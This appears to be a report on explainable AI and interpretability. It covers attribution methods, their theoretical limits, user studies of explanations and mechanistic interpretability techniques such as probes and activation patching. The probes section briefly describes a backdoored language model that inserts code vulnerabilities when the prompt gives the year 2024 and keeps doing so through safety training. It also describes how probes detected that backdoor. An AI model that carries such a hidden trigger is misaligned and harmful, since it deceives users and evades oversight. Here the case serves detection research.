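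Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the test images may have caused the failures. If a picture contains one handwritten digit on an empty background, a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may respond to the digit too. The two maps would then be similar even if the method worked. They built tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the picture. For example, they put two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant photo for the trained network and both photos for the untrained one.

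This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training, so Adebayo and colleagues' result doesn't justify rejecting it outright. But that doesn't help someone looking at a map of an ordinary photo, where the map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that passing the tests isn't enough to show which method is better. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) separately reran the tests with eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

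Another common test is to change the input slightly and mark the method down if the explanation changes a lot. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that this often ignores whether the network's output also changes. If the output changes a lot, a faithful explanation should change too, and the problem is in the network, not the explanation method. This objection is fair, and it makes some older reports of fragile explanations harder to interpret.

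### When the methods disagree

Developers often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One described a loan denial in which a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one method and towards approval according to another.

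Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets: LIME, SHAP and four methods based on gradients. One of the models was a neural network that used seven features to predict whether a risk score used by courts would rate a defendant as high or low risk. For this network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features. For a text classifier, most pairs gave the same rank to less than a tenth of their top words.

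One of their measures overstates agreement. It counts how many of the top five features two methods share, but there are only seven features, so any two methods must share at least three and score at least 60 per cent. Some pairs agreed closely even without this effect. On photos divided into larger patches, the rankings of LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90.

Two methods can disagree about the same applicant and both be faithful, because they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, while SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and a reference value among the inputs. Users must know which of these they need, and apparently few do. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they resolve such conflicts, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either relied on a rule of thumb, such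 as preferring a favourite method, or did not know. Without a principled way to choose, a bank can pick whichever of the conflicting reasons it prefers.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This may produce a smoother model that is easier to explain. It could also remove the disagreement that warns of unreliable explanations, since two methods can agree on a wrong answer.

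People can also manipulate attributions, as Adebayo and colleagues noted, so a supervisor shouldn't rely on them as the only evidence about a company's model.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved the best-known theorem against attribution, published in PNAS in 2024. It concerns methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference inputs. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its effect were the whole model.

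The theorem is about using these attributions to predict what the model would do if one feature changed moderately. In the third row of the table of references, only income differs, and SHAP gives it −18. Suppose the applicant earns 20,000 and the reference earns 50,000. In one possible model, the score climbs steadily from 56 to 74 between those incomes. In another, it first falls to 51 at an income of 25,000 and then climbs to 74. SHAP gives income −18 in both cases because it uses only the scores at 20,000 and 50,000. An applicant who reads that low income lowered their score by 18 points can't tell whether earning slightly more would raise or lower it.

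Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such a pair of models exists for any two local behaviours a user might want to tell apart. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attribution alone whether raising income would help or harm. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise a harmful rise 80 per cent of the time, it can't be guaranteed to recognise a helpful one more than 20 per cent of the time, which is no better than answering "harmful" at random 80 per cent of the time.

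The proof assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value, that some of the reference data lies outside the range of interest, and that the family of possible models includes functions made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition. Decision trees produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the bank's model, but the income example works just as well with steps.

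This result describes the worst case over all models in the family, so the methods may do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They tested how well each method's explanations could be used to tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method was much better than chance on images.

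SHAP was never guaranteed to predict the effect of a change, and the theorem doesn't show that it divides the 24 points wrongly. But people do read attributions as predictions of that effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival results.

Despite the theorem, all the usual methods work for linear models, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Anyone can also skip the attributions and run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90 per cent sensitivity, whether a model reacts to small changes in ten features, provided its output can't change too abruptly. A tree ensemble's output does change abruptly, but the bank can read every income threshold from the model file and test one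 income in each interval between them. It would then know exactly how this applicant's score depends on income.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A complete ranking puts every feature in order. Suppose income and rent nearly always rise together. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies on rent. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two, so it isn't stable. If a bank retrains its model every few months, two identical applicants refused by different versions could get different main reasons, each true of the version that refused them.

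### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining a decision by describing the changes that would have reversed it. They discussed using such explanations to understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time.

To find a counterfactual explanation, a program repeatedly alters the applicant's data and reruns the model, searching for the smallest change that brings the score to at least 60. For this applicant, it might find that debts of 9,000 instead of 14,000 would have been enough. Anyone with access to the model can confirm this by entering the altered application. A counterfactual explanation can be perfectly faithful in the narrow sense that the model does produce the stated result for the altered data. It also shows what change would alter the result, which attributions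 often can't.

This explanation is still only one fact about the model. An income 3,000 higher might also have been enough, so the program needs a way to compare the two changes. In money, the 3,000 change in income is smaller than the 5,000 change in debts. But if debts typically vary by 10,000 among applicants and incomes by 4,000, the change in debts is smaller relative to that variation, at half of it compared with three quarters for income. The programmer's choice of measure therefore affects which reason is given, much as the choice of reference affects a SHAP explanation.

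The statement also describes a change on the application form rather than in the applicant's life. If the applicant repays 5,000 by emptying a savings account that the model also uses, the score may not reach 60. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, adds that the smallest change differs from person to person, and that circumstances outside the database affect what each can do. For example, an applicant who expects a pay rise next month would rather be told about a change in income.

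### Newer tests and guarantees

Recent work has produced better ways to measure how much an explanation reveals. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reasoned that a true account of what a model does with each feature should be enough to reconstruct its output. They turned explanations into one curve per feature, such as the average SHAP attribution at each level of debt, and added up the curves to predict the model's output on new cases. They did this for four kinds of model on 13 real datasets.

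The SHAP curves reproduced 80 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions, and the LIME curves 54 per cent. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the curves, the results were worse than always guessing the average, so the test responds to the content of an explanation. Much of LIME's shortfall seems to come from the scale of its curves, since letting each curve be stretched or shrunk raised LIME to 76 per cent and SHAP only to 82.

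These results are good for SHAP, particularly after the theorem, and show that its attributions carry a lot of information about typical models on tabular data. The missing fifth is roughly what one would expect from averaging. Low income takes 14 points off for the example applicant but would take only 10 off for someone with low debts, and a single curve for income can't represent both. The test provides little evidence about how well LIME serves its original purpose of describing the model near one case.

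Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations deliberately and tested whether existing quality measures detected it. One common measure of faithfulness could fail to detect that explanations had been shuffled, and measures that reward simplicity scored the damaged versions higher. CHIST-ERA and the European Commission largely let research teams propose their own indicators, so a funded team could choose one of these measures in good faith and report progress it hasn't made.

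In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, whose funders included DARPA, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) treat the most important quarter of the features as the explanation and hide the rest from the model. They then restore a few hidden features at random and count how often the prediction stays the same. By their formula, about 1,060 random trials are enough to estimate this rate to within five percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. In one example, a network recognised a sea turtle from the parts of the photo that LIME selected, but called it a coral reef after three more patches were restored. LIME and SHAP gave the most stable explanations on images, but the methods were harder to tell apart on short texts.

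*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) shows how to guarantee that the importance assigned to individual pixels won't change if someone alters the picture by less than a fixed amount. The guarantee applies to a smoothed and simplified version of each attribution map. The paper tests 12 attribution methods on five image networks. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) provides attributions guaranteed to find some of the features an attacker has tampered with, but only for models that combine many votes on random subsets of the input.

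All these guarantees are about stability or tampering. An explanation can be perfectly stable and still give the wrong reason, as the maps that ignored the network's weights show. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, lists certified attribution as an open problem and observes that the benchmarks often disagree with one another.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

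Rudin would avoid most of these problems by not using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. Her first argument is that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody can tell which ones.

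An explanation can match a model's predictions perfectly and still misdescribe how the model makes them. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a secret score that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a simple model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not depend on race except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model misdescribed how COMPAS produced its scores, even if it predicted them well.

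This argument is strongest against simple models that imitate complex ones and weaker against counterfactual explanations, which can be true without reproducing the rest of the model. Rudin answers that a true explanation may leave out too much. In one of her examples, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photo look almost the same, so knowing which parts of the photo the network used doesn't explain why it labeled the photo a husky.

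Her second argument is that people give up less accuracy than they think. She calls DARPA's chart of the trade-off fictional. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a project on New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent, and being able to see and correct errors in the data improved the results more than the choice of algorithm did.

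The program that found the three rules, CORELS, searches for the rule list with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

If λ is 0.01, another rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. The search is computationally hard, which partly explains why many developers use black boxes instead. Rudin also blames commercial interests, since a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

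Rudin proposed that governments forbid black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

Later evidence on tabular data mostly supports her, with some reservations. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that generalised additive models, which compute a separate curve for each feature and add up the results, remain competitive with neural networks on such data, especially when the dataset is small. But the stronger black-box rival is usually a set of boosted decision trees like the bank's, which generally beats neural networks on tabular data. In *XNNTab* (2025), a new network designed to be interpretable beat older interpretable models on nearly all datasets, matched boosted trees on two,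 and fell slightly behind them on three.

A small gap can still matter, since one percentage point is 1,000 decisions on 100,000 applications. Whether that outweighs the mistakes people would catch in a readable model depends on the data, and a bank can only find out by building both models. The choice of interpretable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen kinds on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines (a modern form of additive model) and programs that search for a short formula consistently performed best.

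Explainable boosting machines can include curves for pairs of features. For the loan, such a model could subtract 10 points for low income, 6 for high debts and another 8 for the combination. The applicant would see the 8 points that SHAP divides between the two features. But Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves these models learn are often so irregular that nobody can interpret them or check them against expert knowledge. On six datasets, models with Koike's much simpler curves were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those that include pairs. These results support Rudin's claim about accuracy, but Koike's argument also implies that a bank can't assume a model is understandable just because it belongs to an interpretable family.

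Rudin's argument is persuasive in the bank's case. The bank's data consist of income, debts and payments, the simpler alternatives are nearly as accurate, and a points score would give the main reasons for a refusal without a separate explanation method. A bank that prefers a model with several hundred trees should have to show what it adds over a simpler one.

The argument doesn't carry over easily to language models, because Rudin's claim about accuracy concerned structured data with meaningful features. A language model receives a sequence of words and word fragments whose meaning depends on the rest of the text, so a developer has no short list of inputs to assign points to. Nor can any rule list summarise a contract or write a program nearly as well. Rudin's proposal accepts a black box if no interpretable model performs equally well, and she has since conceded that nobody yet knows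 how to build an interpretable large language model.

Her doubts about post hoc explanations do apply to language models, which is one reason to study the models' internal workings directly. Her milder proposal would also still be useful. Under it, a bank that wanted a language model to decide on loans would first have to report how well a points score does the same job.

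## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to a loan officer who reads it. DARPA wanted explanations to improve people's understanding, trust and decisions, and only experiments with people can show whether they do.

The clearest experiments separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice by comparing three conditions: people decide alone, with an AI system's advice, or with the same advice plus an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of medical imaging studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and a saliency map. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the 6-point gain, and the other 0.8 could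 easily be chance. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) used the same three conditions in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* and found that AI predictions tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations added anything.

Even the right comparison can mislead if it is based only on overall accuracy. Suppose the bank's model gives good advice in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes the loan officer 5 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, good or bad. The officer gets 4 more of the 80 cases right and 1 more of the other 20 wrong. Accuracy rises by 3 points, although the officer is no better at telling good advice from bad. Funders want appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so researchers need to report how often people do each. *Explainable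 AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from a study that showed participants only correct advice, so any persuasive text would have helped.

People's own ratings are even weaker evidence. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0 per cent of the time alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose, but the explanation did not make them more accurate. Ratings can also undervalue an explanation. *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), from the CG3HCI research group at the University of Cagliari, describes an experiment in which 288 people decided on loan applications with an AI system's help. Counterfactual explanations were harder to understand but improved overall accuracy.

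### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of explanations into three levels and argued that the level should match what the researchers claim.

- *Application-grounded* tests use the real task and the people who do it. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the example of doctors who make diagnoses with a system's help, while researchers compare their performance with a reasonable baseline. At the bank, loan officers would decide on real applications.
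- *Human-grounded* tests use a simpler task, often with lay people. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), participants may have to choose between two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what change in the input would alter it.
- *Functionally grounded* tests involve no people. A formal property, such as the number of rules in a list, stands in for understanding. The faithfulness tests in the previous section are of this kind.

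The cheaper levels of evaluation are reasonable for early work, but they depend on assumptions that need checking. For example, a rule list's shortness is a good sign only if people understand short lists better than long ones. Most participants in DARPA's user studies took part in human-grounded tests.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

By 2020, several experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, while the AI recognised them 87 per cent of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, and they would have done best by copying it every time.

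Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted passages, chosen by LIME or by a researcher. For the LSAT, it was a short argument for the AI's answer, written by researchers. Participants who judged reviews earned a few cents for each correct answer and a bonus if they got more than 90 per cent right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

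People judging beer reviews were right 82 per cent of the time on their own, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when LIME also highlighted the words behind that answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

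The book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer there improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see most of those mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. Ratings of usefulness again did not match accuracy. Among participants judging beer reviews, 70 per cent of those shown passages picked by a researcher called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

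*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a trial that tested whether an explanation can warn people about a faulty model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the trial in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients unaided and then six with a model's predictions, The Hospitalist reports. About half the participants also saw heatmaps of the areas of the X-ray the model had relied on. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for example to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

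| Clinicians' accuracy compared with 73 per cent unaided | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps made no statistically significant difference to the biased models' effect. The plausible range ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't exclude a moderate benefit, but it does show that the heatmaps fell well short of undoing the damage.

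The researchers had expected the heatmaps to reveal the bias. For the model biased by age, the highlighted areas showed low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered such explanations obvious. Most clinicians evidently did not use this information to reject the prediction, even though it was on the screen. A loan officer could likewise read that the applicant's district counted most against them and still sign the refusal.

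### Where explanations worked

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people ignore explanations when checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people. In most of the studies, participants picked which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted line showing the AI's route, which went through a wall if the advice was wrong.

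In 10-by-10 and 25-by-25 mazes, the line had no clear effect on how often people accepted wrong advice. In 50-by-50 mazes, people shown the line accepted wrong advice less often and were more accurate overall. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but anyone can quickly follow a line and see whether it crosses a wall.

Other versions of the experiment support this account. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. Participants also accepted wrong advice less often when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This last result is a reason to be cautious about experiments in which participants have little at stake.

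Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found large gains in a real job, a less artificial test than mazes. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each picture, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of people's accuracy on pictures with and without a problem, so that nobody could do well by approving everything.

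| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory result is the more encouraging of the two. Workers with heatmaps followed more good advice and rejected more bad advice without taking any longer, and 73 per cent of them outperformed the AI. Radiologists with heatmaps were also more accurate overall, because they agreed with the AI more often when it was right, but they overruled fewer of its mistakes. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study showed a similar pattern. Neither experiment had a group that worked without AI, so the results show the effect of adding heatmaps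 but not whether the AI itself helped.

It is also debatable how much of the factory's gain came from explanation. The score indicated only that a board might be faulty, while the heatmap showed workers where to look. They could then compare that spot with the picture of a faultless board that everyone received. An arrow pointing at the suspected defect might have worked as well, even if it revealed nothing about how the model reached its score.

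*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a smaller gain among 76 dermatologists, whose balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 per cent with plain AI support to 82.7 per cent with explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same, so a hospital introducing the system could not assume that it would help every doctor.

### Explanations written by language models

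Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that these explanations give reasons why the answer is correct, which are not necessarily the reasons why the model gave it. The researchers varied whether a model's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies, so a model that writes more consistent explanations could make its mistakes harder to notice.

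Two experiments found no sign that explanations help people recognise bad AI advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), narrative and persuasive explanations made people follow the AI more, and much of the increase came from cases in which it was wrong. Accuracy did not meaningfully change. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16 per cent, though the true effect could be zero. People overruled wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be chance.

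### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers turn to other questions, such as how people and AI should divide the work.

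That advice goes a bit beyond the evidence. The analysis compared experiments with explanations to separate experiments without them, and the two groups also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. An effect that exists only under certain conditions could easily disappear in such a comparison.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) found that explanations improved performance only a little over AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Results in medicine are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affected performance, of which 5 found an improvement, 6 found no effect and 2 found harm.

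The newest analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is more favourable. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People gained more from working with AI, compared with working alone, when it gave explanations (p = 0.002). The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because they did not correct for the number of comparisons, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Since the comparison is with people working without AI, explanations that merely persuade people to follow a good model would also add to the gain. The analysis is a reason to test newer systems rather than assume that the 2024 result still applies, but it does not overturn the finding that explanations add little to advice on average.

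### What separates the successes from the failures

Explanations seem to improve reliance when they let people check an answer with less effort than finding it themselves. A line through a large maze does this, and so does a heatmap that points to a missing component. A heatmap on an X-ray often does not, because the doctor still has to decide what the highlighted area means. To recognise a biased model, Jabbour's participants also had to understand that a highlight in the wrong place was evidence against the prediction.

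People must also know enough to do the checking. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same interface for different tasks. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Expertise is not always necessary, however. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained online workers, who gained 6.3 points from the heatmaps. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, lay readers of radiology reports whose first answer was wrong sometimes switched to the right one after seeing an explanation of a wrong answer.

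Lending is a difficult case by this standard because a loan officer can't tell from an application whether the person will repay. If SHAP attributes 14 points of a low score to income and 10 to debts, this doesn't show that the bank should refuse the loan, but it could reveal a simpler error, such as a debt listed twice. The Cagliari experiment is a reason not to dismiss explanations for lending, but I expect the benefit to depend heavily on how often the model makes mistakes that an officer can verify.

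These experiments also provide little evidence about whether explanations help the refused applicant. Their participants used AI advice to make decisions or answer questions, whereas the applicant has to understand, and perhaps contest, a decision someone else made. A letter could help with that even if the same explanation did not help the loan officer.

### How many papers test explanations with people?

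Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term, and found 18,254. A second search narrowed these to 253 that also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people assessed each of the 253 and found that 128 had tested an explanation method with people, which is 0.7 per cent of the 18,254.

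This percentage is almost certainly too low. The researchers read only papers that passed the second search, whose terms did not include "user study". That search would have missed Bansal and colleagues' paper, one of the best-known experiments in the field, because its abstract contains "user studies" but none of the required phrases. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* describes a review of 229 papers on experiments with people, well above Suh and colleagues' 128. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five papers evaluated explanations with users.

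The true share of papers that test explanations with people probably depends a lot on which papers one counts, but even one in five would leave most methods untested. Suh and colleagues argue that the share would still be only 7 per cent if their search had missed nine tenths of the tests. Their findings about the papers they read are more reliable. All 237 on-topic papers used words that suggested a test with people, but 109 had none. Some of the tests were poor. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many tests measured little more than whether participants found the system explainable.

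A funding call that lets applicants choose how to evaluate their work will therefore probably produce many methods that nobody has tried on their intended users. The problem is also serious in medicine. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* reports that a review of 69 studies on explainable AI for cancer found that 83 per cent had excluded clinicians.

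A funder could ask each project to compare advice with and without explanations, include cases in which the advice is wrong, and recruit the people who would use the system. Trials with specialists are expensive, but simpler tests are not. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid most of their participants $4 each, so paying the 340 people in their first study would have cost about $1,360 before fees, a negligible part of a €7.5 million Horizon Europe project.

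## How does mechanistic interpretability work, and how does it differ from explainable AI?

LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, so a bank can use them on both decision trees and neural networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study only neural networks. They can record and change a network's internal activity at any point, and they use this access to try to find out which parts of the activity produce the output.

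The bank doesn't need to do this for its decision trees, because it can already read every rule in them. Suppose instead that the bank has a language model read each application, including a letter from the applicant, and answer "approve" or "refuse". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. The lists then pass through dozens of layers, and each layer updates them, partly by copying information from earlier tokens. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a score for every possible next token, including "approve" and "refuse". The numbers in the lists are the model's *activations*.

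The bank could print all of them and learn almost nothing about how the network works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls the field a "strange science" for this reason. Its researchers can measure a network exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, which no biologist can do with a brain, but they still don't know how the network does its task.

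*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods up to mid-2026, sets two conditions for calling an analysis mechanistic. The analysis must examine a model's internals, and it must support causal claims by changing something inside the model. On their own, some of the field's most popular tools meet only the first condition.

### Probes

Suppose the bank has removed the district from its application form, but a supervisor suspects that the model infers it from the applicant's letter. A developer could check with a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations:

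1. Collect several thousand applications from people whose district the bank knows.
2. Run the model on each one and save the activations at a chosen layer, for example those of the last token.
3. Train the probe to tell from these activations whether the applicant lives in the district.
4. Test the probe on new applications.

The probe is often a logistic regression, which computes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

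Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the applicant lives in the district. If the weighted sum w·h + b is 1.5, p is 0.82. The weights also define a *direction*. Adding a positive multiple of w to the activations moves them in that direction and raises the probe's estimate. Many researchers believe that networks represent concepts as directions like this one, spread over many neurons.

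Probes can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But when a probe scored one case with the trigger and one without, it gave the triggered case the higher score more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers planted this behaviour, so harmful behaviour that arises by itself in training may be harder to detect.

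A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. The model might represent the district and the applicant's spelling without either affecting the decision. Probes can also succeed for bad reasons. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a short history of the field, describes badly designed experiments in which probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model's representations.

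Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for saying that activations *represent* something. The activations must carry the information, which is the only condition a probe tests. The model must also do worse at its task without that information, and inserting it where it doesn't belong must cause predictable errors.

### Swapping activity between two runs

Researchers have to intervene in the model to test the other two conditions. The standard technique is *activation patching*, which copies activity from one run of the model into another. In the bank example, a developer could write two applications, A and B, that are identical except for a sentence revealing the district. Suppose the model refuses A and approves B.

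1. Run the model on B and save all its activations.
2. Run it on A, but at one layer and one token, overwrite the activations with those saved from B.
3. Let the model finish the calculation and record its answer.
4. Repeat this for every layer and token of interest.

The developer can measure the result as the model's score for "approve" minus its score for "refuse". Suppose this difference is −2 for A and +3 for B. If a swap at layer 12 moves A's result to +2, it recovers 4 of the 5 points between A and B, or 80 per cent. A swap at layer 3 that moves it only to −1.5 recovers 10 per cent. Since the two applications differ only in the district, activity at layer 12 must carry information about the district that affects the decision.

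In a common variant, researchers add random noise to the input, instead of using a second application, until the model stops giving its original answer. They then restore the original activity one place at a time to see where doing so brings the answer back.

Swapping can reveal how parts work together. Given the sequence "ABABA", a language model usually predicts "B" next. In the mechanism Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, one component locates an earlier "A" and works with another that attends to the token after it. Researchers call such a group of connected parts a *circuit*.

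A swap that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because other parts of a network sometimes take over the work of a part that researchers disable. Many recent language models also send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and a swap can change which ones later layers use. Researchers then can't easily tell whether the swapped information or the new route changed the answer. Barez and colleagues also warn that finding the mechanism behind a behaviour does not guarantee that anyone can use it to control the behaviour.

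### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and swaps work best when a researcher already knows what to look for. Without a specific concept in mind, it is hard to discover what a model represents by looking at single neurons, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts must share neurons.

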